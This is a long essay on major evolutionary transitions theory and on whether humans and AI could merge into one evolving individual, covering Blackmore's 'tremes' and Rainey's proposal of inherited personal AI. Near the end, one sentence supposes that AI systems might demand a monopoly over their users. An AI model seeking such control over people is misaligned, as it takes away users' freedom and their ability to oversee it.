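# Major evolutionary transitions and the absorption of humans into machine culture

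## What a major evolutionary transition is

A major evolutionary transition is an event in the history of life that changed how living things store and pass on heritable information, or that joined entities that had reproduced independently into a larger unit. For example, genes that once copied themselves separately became linked on chromosomes, bacteria began living permanently inside other cells, and single cells gave rise to animals and plants. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry grouped these events in a 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, and argued that they have enough in common for one theory to cover them.

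Some biologists now ask whether another transition could happen with humans as the parts. Mitochondria, which supply most of a complex cell's usable energy, descend from a bacterium that once lived on its own, and the question is whether people could similarly become parts of some machine-run whole. In *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions*, Carmel, Shavit and colleagues (2023) report a proposal by the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey that a higher-level organism may emerge from a symbiosis between humans and some form of AI, provided that offspring inherit the interactions that affect survival and reproduction. In the journal issue that their article introduces, Daniel McShea gives four reasons to think that humans have not undergone such a transition, are not undergoing one and are not likely to soon. Carmel and colleagues call the field largely speculative.

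To get any further, one needs to know what would count as a transition, and biologists have more than one answer.

### The 1995 theory

The original list had eight entries. Replicating molecules came together in compartments, the forerunners of cells. Separate genes joined into chromosomes. RNA had served as both gene and enzyme until DNA and proteins, linked by the genetic code, took over those roles. Simple cells gave rise to complex (eukaryotic) cells, which have a nucleus and mitochondria. Sexual populations arose from asexual ones, many-celled organisms from single cells, and insect colonies with sterile workers from solitary insects. The last entry was human societies with language.

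In *The major evolutionary transitions*, a short statement of the theory, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) did not attribute the transitions on this list to a law of rising complexity. Evolutionary theory does not require lineages to grow more complex, and most have not. Those that did may have done so through these transitions.

Many of the events involve a loss of independence. A replicator is anything that is copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. Replicators that could replicate on their own before a transition "can replicate only as part of a larger whole" afterwards. That phrase comes from the 1995 book, and *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, an article by the philosopher of science Samir Okasha named after the book, takes it as the best definition of a major transition. The loss is usually permanent, because a unit that has reproduced inside something else for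 long enough tends to lose the means of reproducing outside it. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry called this contingent irreversibility. A mitochondrion set free today would die because it has lost most of the genes it would need.

Natural selection can produce such an arrangement because units in a group can achieve something that the same number of isolated units could not, a benefit called synergy. Mark Pagel's review, *Selfish rebels in a parliament of genes* (Times Higher Education, 1995), repeats an example from the book, in which two men with an oar each can row a boat, while one man with one oar goes in circles.

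Division of labour is the most common source of it. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) state that specialising is beneficial only when returns on a task accelerate, meaning that each extra unit of effort adds more output than the last. Suppose two cells each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks, and output on a task equals the square of the effort. If both cells split their effort evenly, each produces a quarter of a unit on each task, so the pair produces half a unit per task. If each cell specialises in a different task, the pair produces one unit per task, twice as much. If output instead equals the square root of effort, returns diminish, and two generalists produce about 1.4 units per task while two specialists produce only one. Some cyanobacteria are an example of the first case. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which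 quickly breaks down the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, so separate cells do the two jobs much better than one cell doing both.

The benefit alone does not hold a group together, because cheats can exploit it. A cheat here means a unit that gains from the work of others without doing its share, whether or not it has any intentions. Cheats leave more copies than the units in their group that do the work, so unless something stops them, they spread and the group's advantage disappears. *The Units of Selection* (Lewontin, 1970) described real cases decades before the transitions theory existed. In a mutant strain of the mould *Neurospora*, defective mitochondria displace normal ones, apparently by suppressing their replication. In a mutant of another mould, *Aspergillus*, a defective particle also increases relative to the normal kind within the cell, but a mould left with only the defective kind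 dies, and the two pressures balance.

Kinship and control by the rest of the group both keep cheats in check. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton, a costly act of help can spread when *rB* > *C*, where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their genetic relatedness. Full siblings have an *r* of one half, so the benefit must be more than double the cost. The cells of a body all descend from one fertilised egg, so *r* is close to one and almost any useful act of help can spread. Control by the group can be seen among genes. Some genes bias reproduction in their own favour, for instance by causing a parent to produce offspring of only one sex. Pagel noted that natural populations soon evolve mutations elsewhere in the genome that switch such genes off.

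### Information and individuals

The 1995 theory describes transitions in terms of two kinds of change. The first is a change in how heritable information is stored and transmitted. The second is the formation of a new evolutionary individual, a unit that varies, reproduces and passes on its traits, so that natural selection can act on it as a whole. A transition of this second, narrower kind is called a transition in individuality.

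The most important informational property of an inheritance system is how many different messages it can carry. Early systems transmit only a few types, far fewer than there are individuals, which Szathmáry calls limited heredity. DNA and human language allow unlimited heredity, in which the possible sequences vastly outnumber all the individuals that will ever exist, and evolution can keep producing new ones.

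An event can rank high on one dimension and low on the other. The genetic code completely changed the medium of inheritance by letting proteins do the chemical work while nucleic acids stored the hereditary information. Yet La, Grochau-Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*, argue that neither the genetic code nor language produced a new unit of selection. Lichens come close to the opposite case, since a fungus and an alga form something much like a single organism, but each keeps the genetic system it had before. The same paper adds that when Maynard Smith first wrote about these transitions, in 1988, he covered only how the levels of life arose, from genes to cells to organisms, and that the informational dimension was added later.

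Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, defends grouping new kinds of individuals with new kinds of inheritance as "a feature rather than a bug". This is reasonable, because new individuals often need new inheritance to work. A many-celled body depends on cells that keep their type when they divide, which requires a record of cell type in addition to the DNA sequence that all the cells share, known as epigenetic inheritance. An insect colony needs signals and some social learning before it can act as a unit. Carmel and colleagues say that the two processes often coincide but not always, which is probably correct.

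### The 2015 revision

Szathmáry revised the list in light of twenty years of research. He made the origin of chromosomes part of the origin of cells, and the origin of sex part of the origin of the complex cell. Sex does not need its own entry, he argues, because mating pairs do not become building blocks of anything larger or give rise to further mating pairs. He also added the origin of plastids, the bodies that carry out photosynthesis in plants and algae, as a major transition. The revised list has seven transitions, each with something on both dimensions.

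| Transition | What became a new whole | What was new in inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| First cells | Genes enclosed in compartments that reproduce | Genetic information packaged in cells, then in chromosomes |
| Genetic code and simple cells | Molecular networks that had used partly different codes | A symbolic code linking genes to proteins |
| Complex cells | Different cells that came together and stayed | A genome spread over compartments, with genes read in one place and proteins made in another |
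| Plastids | A complex cell and a photosynthetic partner | A further genetic compartment |
| Many-celled organisms | Cells that stick together and specialise | Epigenetic inheritance of cell type |
| Insect and similar societies | Colonies with reproductive and non-reproductive members | Signalling and social learning |
| Human societies with language | Large groups of non-relatives with a negotiated division of labour | Language with complex syntax |

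The second entry looks odd in the middle column, and Szathmáry disagrees with La and colleagues about it. He starts with two cell lineages whose genetic codes overlap only in part. Gene exchange brings both codes into one cell, and each code's distinctive amino acids end up in the proteins that run the other code. Neither set of machinery can then replicate without the other, so Szathmáry counts this as a true union of formerly independent replicators. Nobody can observe these events, so his reconstruction is unlikely to convince a reader who doubts that the code belongs on the list.

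Szathmáry also divides each transition into three phases, following the biologist Andrew Bourke. In formation, the units come together. In maintenance, something keeps the group from falling apart. In transformation, the group goes on evolving as a whole and acquires features that no loose collection would have. The sequence is fairly clear for plastids. A cell engulfed a photosynthetic bacterium, plastid genes moved to the cell's nucleus, and the cell came to import proteins into the plastid and regulate its division. In multicellular organisms, cells first grouped together because being bigger was an advantage. Control over cell division followed, and then an early separation between the cells that produce eggs and sperm and the cells that die with the body. Szathmáry concedes that nobody can yet clearly separate the phases in every case.

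Human societies remain at the end of the list, though Szathmáry grants that they do not qualify by the standard of a body or a beehive, because human groups form and dissolve too easily. The case for including them is cultural: language has unlimited heredity, groups differ in their customs and institutions, and some groups flourish and are imitated while others decline. West and colleagues leave humans off their own list.

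### Three conditions for natural selection

The discussion so far has relied on the idea of a unit on which natural selection can act. Lewontin gave the standard account of what this requires. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), the different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affect those rates (heredity). The population evolves as long as all three conditions hold. In a 1985 restatement, reproduced in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Lewontin calls these conditions necessary and sufficient.

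Lewontin's conditions for natural selection became famous because they are so general. They don't require genes, and Lewontin pointed out that cultural inheritance would serve as well as any other kind. They don't require life either. Lewontin cites experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues in which bare RNA molecules evolved in a test tube that held a copying enzyme and raw materials. When the experimenters added a compound that interferes with copying, ordinary RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the compound, both doubled every minute. Selection doesn't require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains growing in unlimited broth undergo selection if one divides faster.

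The conditions apply to any entity, including a group. Groups of a given kind meet them if they differ from one another, some produce more new groups than others, and new groups resemble the particular groups they came from. A mule is a healthy, well-integrated organism, but it leaves no offspring and so cannot evolve, as Wilmsen and Kost (2026) observe in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*. Bacterial films also fail to meet the conditions, because their members scatter and reassemble with new partners, so no line of descent connects one film to the next. A human–AI composite, meaning a person or group of people together with an AI system, would have to meet the same conditions, however useful or tightly knit it was.

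### Fraternal and egalitarian transitions

In a 1997 review of the book, David Queller sorted transitions by whether the units that join are alike. They are alike in a fraternal transition, as when cells form a body, and different in an egalitarian one, as when two different microbes form one complex cell. Wilmsen and Kost describe the usual routes to these transitions as "staying together" and "coming together".

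The difference affects almost everything else about a transition. Like units have nothing to trade at first, so they gain from size and specialise later. Kinship limits conflict among them. It also permits an extreme division of labour in which most parts give up reproduction, because a sterile worker bee or a skin cell still helps pass on copies of its own genes. West and colleagues find that organisms have become permanently multicellular only where daughter cells stick together after division, which makes the group a clone. Slime moulds, whose cells live apart and gather when food runs out, have remained multicellular only part of the time.

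Units of different kinds bring complementary skills from the start, but kinship can't restrain conflict between them. According to Szathmáry, fairness in reproduction does so instead. If a microbe passes from a host only to that host's offspring, it leaves more descendants when the host does, so harming the host harms its own line. Where partners have to find each other again in every generation, the host may punish those that don't cooperate, as squid do when they expel luminous bacteria that fail to glow. Neither partner can give up reproduction for the other's sake, because neither can produce the other's offspring, just as a fungal cell in a lichen never gives rise to an alga.

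A union of people and machines would join unlike units, so it is best compared with the egalitarian transitions. The sterile worker bee is therefore a poor model for the human part. If the analogy with biology holds, a composite would still need a continuing supply of both human and machine components, and the question would be who or what controls the rate at which each is produced.

### Two kinds of group selection

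"Group selection" refers to two different processes, which biologists call multilevel selection 1 and 2. In multilevel selection 1, selection acts on individuals who live in groups, and biologists count the individuals. In multilevel selection 2, selection acts on groups that themselves reproduce, and biologists count the groups.

A made-up case shows how the first works. One group has eight cooperators and two cheats; another has two cooperators and eight cheats. In the first group, where help is plentiful, each cooperator leaves four offspring and each cheat five. In the second, each cooperator leaves one and each cheat two. Cheats do better in both groups, so the cooperators' share falls from 80 to 76 per cent in the first and from 20 to 11 per cent in the second. But across the whole population, cooperators rise from 50 to 57 per cent, because the cooperative group produces 42 offspring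 and the other only 18. The gain lasts only if the groups keep breaking up and re-forming with uneven shares of cooperators, since cheats would otherwise take over every group. The groups themselves do not reproduce in this example; they are only the surroundings in which individuals do well or badly.

Szathmáry's example of the second kind is the stochastic corrector model, which dates from 1986. It describes primitive cells that each need a balanced set of genes to grow, although some of those genes copy themselves faster than others. Within each cell, the fast genes crowd out the slow ones. But cells with a balanced set grow and divide soonest, and when a cell divides, its genes go to the two daughters at random, so even an unbalanced parent sometimes has a balanced daughter. Selection among cells therefore keeps restoring the balance that competition within them disrupts. This works because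 each cell holds few genes compared with the number of cells in the population, genes do not migrate between cells, and every cell has exactly one parent.

A transition in individuality is, roughly, a passage from the first process to the second. Okasha, in earlier work that Szathmáry discusses, divided this passage into three stages. At first, a group's fitness is the average fitness of its members. Later, it is a separate quantity but still proportional to that average. In the last stage it is no longer proportional, and a body can thrive while nearly all its cells leave no descendants beyond it. Szathmáry accepts this account for fraternal transitions but denies that egalitarian ones ever reach the last stage, because both partners must keep reproducing.

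### The complex cell as a worked case

Nearly everyone accepts the origin of the complex cell as a major transition, so it is a good test for all these definitions. A bacterium entered another microbe, an archaeon, and its descendants became mitochondria. The details are less certain than textbook drawings suggest. Some researchers hold that the host could already engulf prey and took in the bacterium that way. Others hold that engulfing takes too much energy for a cell without mitochondria, so the partnership must have come first. Szathmáry finds the energy argument weak but admits that how the transition happened had become less clear over the preceding twenty years.

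The origin of mitochondria clearly meets the 1995 criterion, because bacteria that once reproduced alone now reproduce only inside cells. The dependence is not quite mutual, since most complex cells would die without mitochondria but a few single-celled lineages have lost them and survived.

Lewontin's conditions hold for the whole cell. Cells differ, they divide at different rates, and a daughter cell receives both its nuclear genes and its mitochondria from the same parent. The event also counts as a transition on the informational dimension, because the new cell had genes in more than one compartment. The nucleus separated the reading of genes from the making of proteins, which allowed far more elaborate control of genes. The energy from mitochondria also let cells carry and use many more genes.

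The origin of mitochondria was an egalitarian transition, because the partners were different organisms with different abilities. Both therefore still reproduce, but over time the mitochondria came to divide in step with the cell. Before then, selection could act on bacteria that did better in some hosts than in others, which is selection on individuals in groups. Once the partners descended together, selection could act on the pair as a reproducer. The stochastic corrector model applies to a host with a single unsynchronised partner and shows how this change could happen, although Szathmáry remarks that there is curiously little modelling of this origin.

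West and colleagues use a stricter pair of conditions, mutual dependence and negligible conflict within the group, and they judge that the complex cell meets both. But "negligible" is a matter of degree, because a mitochondrion can still spread at its cell's expense more than a billion years after the union, as in Lewontin's moulds.

### Do the events belong together?

Several authors think the 1995 list mixes things that do not belong in one theory. McShea and Carl Simpson complained that "major transition" had come to mean any event an author found important. Okasha would remove the genetic code, the change from RNA to DNA, sex and language, and keep only the cases in which free-living units formed a larger one. Okasha argues that these cases are objectively similar enough to be what philosophers call a natural kind, with fraternal and egalitarian transitions as sub-kinds. La and colleagues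 take much the same view, and West and colleagues also leave out the code, sex and language. Szathmáry replies that new individuals and new inheritance are empirically linked. The link is real, but it does not show that either one alone is enough for a major transition.

The choice of definition matters for the question about humans and AI. Under the broad definition, a new medium for storing and transmitting culture might count as a major transition by itself, whatever happened to the people who used it. The narrow definition would require humans and machines to reproduce as a unit. It is the better test here, because the worry is that humans will become parts of a larger whole, as mitochondria became parts of cells.

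Researchers also disagree about whether major transitions can be predicted. Szathmáry holds that if independent reproducers join, gain from complementary functions and show some novelty in inheritance, even in rudimentary form, the population is "definitely on its way" to a major transition. That seems too strong. Okasha points out that moderate cooperation may be stable, and that transitions may need rare conditions or luck. Many-celled life arose more than twenty times by Szathmáry's own count, but the great majority of bacterial lineages have stayed single-celled for billions of years. Wilmsen and Kost find many intermediate associations today, with no way to tell whether they could ever complete a transition.

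## Digital technology as a new system of inheritance

Maynard Smith thought that people were already living through another transition, the electronic revolution, in which information passes electronically between people and between generations. He told Richard Dawkins in an April 1997 interview (Web of Stories, *Examples of major transitions in evolution*) that language was the last transition in the 1995 book but not the last that would ever happen, and that the book did not deal with "the transition we're now living through". *The origins of life* (Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, 1999), written for general readers, also suggested that electronic storage and transmission may be a further major transition. Szathmáry did not add it to the list when he revised the theory in 2015.

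Dawkins then remarked that almost all the transitions except language also brought selfish entities together into a new entity at the next level up, and Maynard Smith agreed. On this view, language, the closest precedent for the electronic revolution, did not combine entities into a larger one. This is a problem for anyone who uses digital technology to argue that humans are becoming parts of a larger whole.

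### Genes, words and files

The argument from information is that digital storage may bring about a major evolutionary transition, because some earlier changes in how information is inherited were major transitions. For most of the history of life, heritable information passed from parent to offspring in molecules. Animals that learn from one another added another route, and language allowed much more information to pass that way. Digital storage now offers a route that is faster and more accurate than speech.

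*The evolution of information in the major transitions* (Jablonka and Lamb, 2006) defines heredity broadly enough to cover all these cases. Heredity occurs when a receiver rebuilds the organisation of a sender, so that differences among senders lead to similar differences among receivers. This usually happens through reproduction, but it can happen through communication, as when a young bird learns a courtship song. The paper also applies the concept of information to things that living beings design, so the concept extends to computers.

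*Information in the Biosphere* (Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp, 2016) concludes that a major transition is already in progress. It compares carriers of information partly by accuracy. The error rate is between one in ten thousand and one in a million for RNA copying, and between one in a hundred million and one in ten billion for DNA copying. Digital error rates start at about one in a million, but engineers can reduce them far below those of DNA.

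Gillings and colleagues also compare the amounts of digital and genetic information. The world stored about 5 zettabytes (5 × 10²¹ bytes) of digital information in 2014. One byte can encode four nucleotide pairs, so the genomes of all 7.2 billion people alive that year would fit into about 10¹⁹ bytes, roughly a five-hundredth of the digital total. The DNA in all the cells on Earth comes to about 1.3 × 10³⁷ bytes. Gillings and colleagues estimate that digital storage grows by 30 to 38 per cent a year and expect it to match the DNA total in about 110 years. That assumes 38 per cent growth; at 30 per cent it would take about 135 years. In either case storage would have to double about 51 times, and they accept that continued expansion will need more energy or a major technical advance.

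These quantities have little bearing on evolution. The biosphere figure counts the DNA in every cell, including trillions of near-identical genomes from each human body. The digital total presumably includes every duplicate of a popular video. A virus with a few thousand nucleotides meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but a vast archive that nobody copies does not.

Some online posts spread widely while others are never copied, and computer viruses compete with antivirus software across huge networks with little human involvement. Copying errors are rare, but people and programs can recombine material from almost anywhere. Most changes are also deliberate, like the more than 750 million edits that people had made to Wikipedia by the time Gillings and colleagues wrote their paper. They therefore call digital evolution more Lamarckian than Darwinian, meaning that improvements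 made on purpose pass directly to later copies, although selection can still act on those copies.

Gillings and colleagues see two possible outcomes. Biological and digital information could compete through natural selection, or they could fuse into a "superorganism" whose parts divide the work with little conflict. People would become parts of a larger whole only in the second case. To support the possibility of fusion, Gillings and colleagues quote Queller's remark that major changes in how information is transmitted "very often arise when lower-level units coalesce". But Queller is describing unions that give rise to a new way of transmitting information. Digital technology appeared without any such union, so his remark gives little reason to expect one later.

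### Blackmore's third replicator

The psychologist Susan Blackmore reaches a more radical conclusion from universal Darwinism, which *Memes and Tremes* (Blackmore, 2018) describes as the principle that evolution inevitably begins when any kind of information is copied with variation and selection.

In *Temes*, Blackmore (2010) argues that Earth has had two replicators and is now acquiring a third. The first was genes. The second was memes, Dawkins's term for the sounds, skills and habits that began to spread by copying when humans started to imitate each other. Memes competed for the use of human brains and, in Blackmore's view, drove the evolution of larger brains. People built computers to store and spread memes, but computers are now beginning to copy, vary and select information themselves. Blackmore called this information, the third replicator, "temes", short for technological memes,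 and later "tremes".

Blackmore defines a treme as "information copied, varied and selected by machine". A song on the Internet is still a meme if a person wrote it and people decide whether to pass it on. On this account, a product of one replicator has twice become the copying machinery for the next. Genes built the humans who copied memes, and memes led to the computers that copy tremes.

In 2010 Blackmore guessed that very little information met this definition, though the amount was growing. The early examples were search engines, automatically generated spam websites, and computer viruses that their creators had abandoned. According to *Memes and Tremes*, the Royal Society of Victoria's report of a later talk, machines now do all three jobs independently of humans. Its examples include software at Amazon and Google that varies and selects advertisements for each user. This is weak evidence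 of independence, because such software presumably favours the advertisements that people respond to. Human preferences would then still determine which ones spread, even if no human reviewed the selection.

Blackmore calls humans "stepping stones from one replicator to the next". Machines still need people to run the power stations, but the human role becomes less significant as tremes use more energy and resources. In a reply to a reader, Blackmore wrote that people may end up as little more than energy providers in a larger system that absorbs them, much as other cells took in mitochondria. People could influence this vast evolutionary process but never control it, because they are inside it. The comparison with mitochondria is only a suggestion, and Blackmore does not explain how people and machines would come to reproduce together.

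### Is there a third replicator?

Several readers of Blackmore's essay doubted that anything new had appeared. Hans-Cees Speel pointed out that governments, laws and religions also have unintended effects that individuals cannot escape. These institutions consist of ordinary memes, so technology that escapes human control need not involve a new replicator. Blackmore replied that people still copy, vary and select institutional memes, and that a new replicator exists only when machines do all three. This answers Speel, but her case still depends on how much selection machines do by themselves.

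The roboticist Alan Winfield objected that most of the Internet was just human culture in digital form. The indexes that search engines compile for their own use might be an exception, but they differ too much between systems to form much of a common culture. Blackmore agreed and said that only the small machine-made part of the Internet counted. Winfield also described robots in a Bristol laboratory that imitate one another's behaviour. They copy imperfectly and choose which behaviours to repeat, so the behaviours evolve over successive rounds of imitation until the batteries run out after about an hour and a half. Blackmore thought these might be among the first autonomous treme machines, but was unsure whether a treme had to be digital.

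The philosopher John Wilkins had already raised a deeper objection in *Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (Evolving Thoughts, 2009). He once watched someone isolate pure DNA, and it copied nothing in the test tube. DNA needs a cell to copy it, and the cell needs an environment. Wilkins concludes that evolution depends on reproducers, which are material things that develop and produce others like themselves. Culture evolves because people reproduce it, although most of it has no exact code like that of genes. If machines become reproducers, they will evolve too, but Wilkins sees nothing special about that because every new species is a new kind of reproducer.

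Blackmore answers some related objections in her essay. For instance, she concedes that some memes are not discrete units but insists that others are. Wilkins's objection that memes lack a code is much weaker against tremes, because computer files have an exact code. But he is right that a code alone does nothing. To find out whether humans could become parts of a larger individual, we have to ask what reproduces, and that may not be the thing that stores the information.

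Even if Blackmore is right that tremes are a third replicator, humans would not necessarily become parts of a larger organism. A cold virus evolves while using human cells to copy itself, yet nobody regards the patient and the virus as one organism. Tremes could likewise exploit people to copy themselves, or eventually copy themselves without people.

### What happens to the older carrier

DNA is the best-known example of a new carrier of inherited information displacing an old one. It took over the storage of genes from RNA, probably because it is more stable, which would have mattered more as genes joined into longer molecules. RNA was left with intermediate tasks, such as carrying copies of genes to where the cell makes proteins, helping to assemble the proteins, and regulating other genes. Jablonka and Lamb add that RNA probably still replicates in complex cells, so it may never have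 entirely lost its role in heredity.

In a digital equivalent, machines would hold a society's knowledge and determine how to use it, while people would carry messages and instructions between the machines. Humans would lose standing, even if they remained useful.

In his interview, Maynard Smith said language produced a dual inheritance system, in which people transmit information in parallel "by words and by genes". Words did not replace genes in building the body, but they changed which genes succeeded. Jablonka and Lamb suggest that early humans at first had to learn every element of their communication, and that selection then favoured the fastest learners until part of the ability became genetic. In their survey of the transitions, new inheritance systems generally join older ones, and human societies have genetic, epigenetic, behavioural and symbolic inheritance together.

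Whether a new carrier of information replaces the old one probably depends on whether it can do the old one's job. DNA is so similar to RNA that fairly simple changes to the existing copying machinery would have let cells use it. Language cannot do the job of genes, but digital storage can clearly replace books and much of human memory. Gillings and colleagues estimate that less than 1 per cent of technologically stored information was digital in the mid-1980s and more than 99 per cent by the time they wrote.

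Digital storage can also hold genetic sequences, which spoken language never did in any useful way. Researchers have already rebuilt a bacterial genome from a digital record, and Gillings and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to doing the same for multicellular organisms. But a synthetic genome still needs a living cell to run it, as Wilkins's test tube example suggests. Computers are therefore far more likely to reduce the role of human memory than that of human genes.

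Another difference from the case of RNA is that computers are mostly outside human bodies, and a person and a computer can each outlast the other. DNA worked inside the same cells as RNA and survived or died with them. The website The Origin of Life distinguishes new carriers that arise inside existing organisms from those that have bodies of their own, and notes that separate bodies leave less scope for symbiosis.

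### From a new carrier to a larger individual

RNA was already part of a cell when DNA took over its role of storing genetic information, and the cell was still a single cell afterwards. Likewise, a person who lost influence to a machine would not be absorbed into a larger individual for that reason alone.

Jablonka and Lamb compared the transitions on several features. Two are especially useful here: whether each transition added a new type of hereditary information, and whether it built a new unit out of previously autonomous ones.

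| Transition | New type of hereditary information | New unit made of formerly autonomous units |
|---|---|---|
| RNA to DNA | Yes | No |
| Genetic code and proteins | No | No |
| Complex cells | No | Yes |
| Many-celled organisms | No | Yes |
| Animal social groups | Yes | Yes |
| Human societies with language | Yes | No |

Every combination of the two changes occurs, so neither guarantees the other. Szathmáry's revised list pairs them in every case, but partly because he defines new inheritance more broadly, to include the rearrangement of genes into separate compartments of a cell.

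The origin of DNA is a good test because it may have happened in either of two ways. Jablonka and Lamb describe a change within cells that already used RNA. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, describes a hypothesis in which a DNA virus infected such a cell. The virus at first relied on the cell to reproduce, but over many generations its DNA took over the functions of the cell's RNA genome, which became redundant and disappeared. Turney counts this as a fusion of two entities. DNA is the new carrier in both accounts, but only the second involves a union. The virus and the cell formed a union because they came to reproduce together, which doesn't depend on the chemistry of DNA.

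The argument from information therefore works only if people and digital systems come to reproduce together, as units that meet Lewontin's conditions. Faster copying and larger archives do not satisfy this requirement. Rainey tries to satisfy it by proposing a human–AI composite.

Dependence on a shared information system does not make a group an individual either. Members of a sexual population cannot reproduce alone, and their genes circulate through the whole population, but Jablonka and Lamb deny that the population is an individual, because it is not an integrated whole that reproduces as a unit. Digital networks are similar in this respect. A family may rely on a search engine every day, but its children use the same one as the neighbours rather than inheriting a family version.

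Blackmore's comparison with mitochondria has the same gap. Mitochondria became parts of the cell by coming to reproduce only inside it, not simply by supplying it with energy. An engineer at a power station also supplies energy to data centres, but does not depend on them to have children.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) applies a similar standard to recent AI. It comments on a paper, co-written by Szathmáry, about AI systems that can themselves evolve. The growing complexity of AI and the use of teams of AI agents resemble features of past transitions, but such changes also happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution, so they are not yet evidence of a major transition. An entirely new realm of intelligent life would qualify, even without humans, as would a symbiosis in which humans and machines evolved together into a new kind of individual.

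## How humans and AI could become one evolving individual

A human–AI composite can evolve as a unit only if it reproduces as a unit, but phones and chatbots do not reproduce. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) argues that a simple rule about what parents pass on to their children would solve this problem. Rainey, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, has since developed the idea in two further papers. One, written with Michael Hochberg of the University of Montpellier, considers an AI system that spans the world. The other compares several ways a composite might form, including through business firms.

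Rainey thinks people are very unlikely ever to form anything like a beehive, but sees far more scope for them to unite with AI, a partner unlike themselves.

### How selection could get started

Theories about how new kinds of individuals evolve can easily become circular. Biologists usually explain complicated traits such as reproduction by natural selection, but selection can't act on groups as units until the groups reproduce, so it can't explain why they began to. Rainey avoids this circularity by proposing ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions make groups vary, reproduce and resemble their parent groups before they can do so by themselves.

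In one thought experiment, reeds stand some distance apart in a pond. A single cell settles on each reed and multiplies into a mat at the surface, where oxygen is plentiful. The gaps between reeds keep the mats separate, so they can differ. Each mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks. A cell from another mat then drifts to the empty reed and founds a new mat that resembles the one it left. The cells have no ability to build a many-celled body, but the mats already meet Lewontin's conditions because of the spacing of the reeds. Slow-growing cells that make a durable mat can therefore do better in the long run than fast-growing cells that soon sink theirs. In time the mats may evolve their own way of reproducing and no longer need the reeds. Rainey's group has tried parts of this scheme on bacteria in the laboratory.

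Human societies can build scaffolds out of laws, customs and religious rules, all of which already affect what children receive from their parents.

### The inherited assistant

In Rainey's thought experiment, the scaffold is a law that everyone must have a personal AI and that parents must have the contents of theirs copied to a new device for each child. Rainey (2023) explains in an essay for the magazine *Max Planck Research* that devices and operating systems can change rapidly, as long as children receive the state of the algorithms that learned to respond to their parents.

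This law would give a person and their personal AI, as a pair, the properties that selection requires. Pairs would vary, because people differ and each AI has learned from a different user. They would reproduce, because each new child would come with a new copy of an AI. They would have heredity, because children resemble their parents through genes and the child's AI would resemble the parent's through copying. Engineers would not need to put anything into human eggs or sperm for the AI to be inherited.

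The differences between human-AI pairs would also have to affect how many children people have. Rainey thinks they would, because phone apps already influence people's health and choice of partner, and an AI that learns from its user could have much larger effects.

Suppose that children receive their AI from their mothers and that two versions are equally common. Mothers with version A raise three children on average, perhaps because it notices illness sooner, and mothers with version B raise two. In the next generation, 60 per cent of children will have version A, and in the one after, 69 per cent will. Now suppose instead that every child gets whatever system is on sale that year. Mothers with version A still raise more children, but those children are no more likely than anyone else's to have version A, so its advantage does not lead to evolution.

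Rainey applies the same reasoning to the microbes that live in and on the human body. If babies got these microbes only from their mothers and never picked up others, people and their microbes would evolve as units, as some insects do with the bacteria that live inside them.

### Why dependence should grow

At first, the AI would depend completely on people, while people could manage without the AI. Rainey expects selection on the pairs to change this imbalance rapidly. Once the two partners reproduce together, anything that helps the pair will spread, whichever partner it arises in.

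More reliable inheritance is one way humans and AI could move closer to becoming a single evolving individual. Rainey explains this with communities of two kinds of bacteria. Suppose that only one in ten new communities resembles its parent, and that a mutation then makes the two kinds interact more closely, so that half of the new communities do. If the parent community was successful, its line will soon replace the others, because far more of its offspring are successful too. Closer ties between partners therefore tend to spread along with the more reliable inheritance they produce. In the *Max Planck Research* essay, Rainey applies this to people and calls it "more than conceivable" that personal AI systems will become physically connected to their users.

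Relaxed selection would work in the same direction. If an AI always does a task for people, such as finding the way home, those who can't do it themselves have just as many children as those who can, and mutations that weaken the ability can accumulate. Eventually people would be unable to raise children without an AI, and the law that started the process would no longer be necessary.

The weak point is that selection would act slowly on humans. Bacteria can go through many generations in a week, but a human generation takes about 25 years. In the example above, version A has an enormous advantage because its users raise 50 per cent more children than other people, yet it would still need about twelve generations, or three centuries, to reach 99 per cent of the population. People may come to rely on AI much sooner through habit, and companies may redesign it every few months. But neither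 change comes from selection on pairs, so a rapid growth in dependence would not by itself show that Rainey's process was under way.

### One parent or two

Under such a law, somebody would have to decide whose AI the child receives. Rainey suggests that inheritance from a single parent would probably work best, as it does for mitochondria. If both parents contributed mitochondria, the two sets could conflict inside the child and harm it, and nothing would stop harmful mitochondrial mutations from spreading. AI systems could conflict in a similar way. If a child started with both parents' systems and kept one, a system that was good at getting itself chosen would spread even if it served the child worse.

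Inheriting an AI from one parent has a drawback that Rainey does not discuss. A mother's AI may suit her temperament and health, but her child has only half of her genes. The combination that worked well for her partly breaks up in every generation, which does not happen when a single cell divides. Selection could still favour systems that suit people in general, but a close match between one family and its AI would be hard to preserve.

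Whoever controls how the AI is copied also controls part of what is inherited. Rainey worries that states and political or religious groups could insert algorithms that steer people towards their own goals, and doubts that the information passed on could ever be free of outside influence. The essay adds that AI systems might demand a monopoly over their users. Such interference could also stop the evolutionary process. If a government replaced every family's AI with the same official version, the AI systems would no longer differ between families, and selection could act only on differences between the humans.

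### Would a hammer qualify?

Parents have long handed tools down to their children. A good hammer can help its owner survive, its design changes over the generations, and people come to depend on it. If a copied AI can become part of a new individual, it seems a hammer could have done so thousands of years ago.

Rainey grants that scaffolding could in principle apply to people and any object. But he argues that an AI learns from its user and responds immediately, largely by itself, while a hammer hardly does so. Person and AI can therefore adapt to each other quickly. Future systems might also influence how information passes to the next generation.

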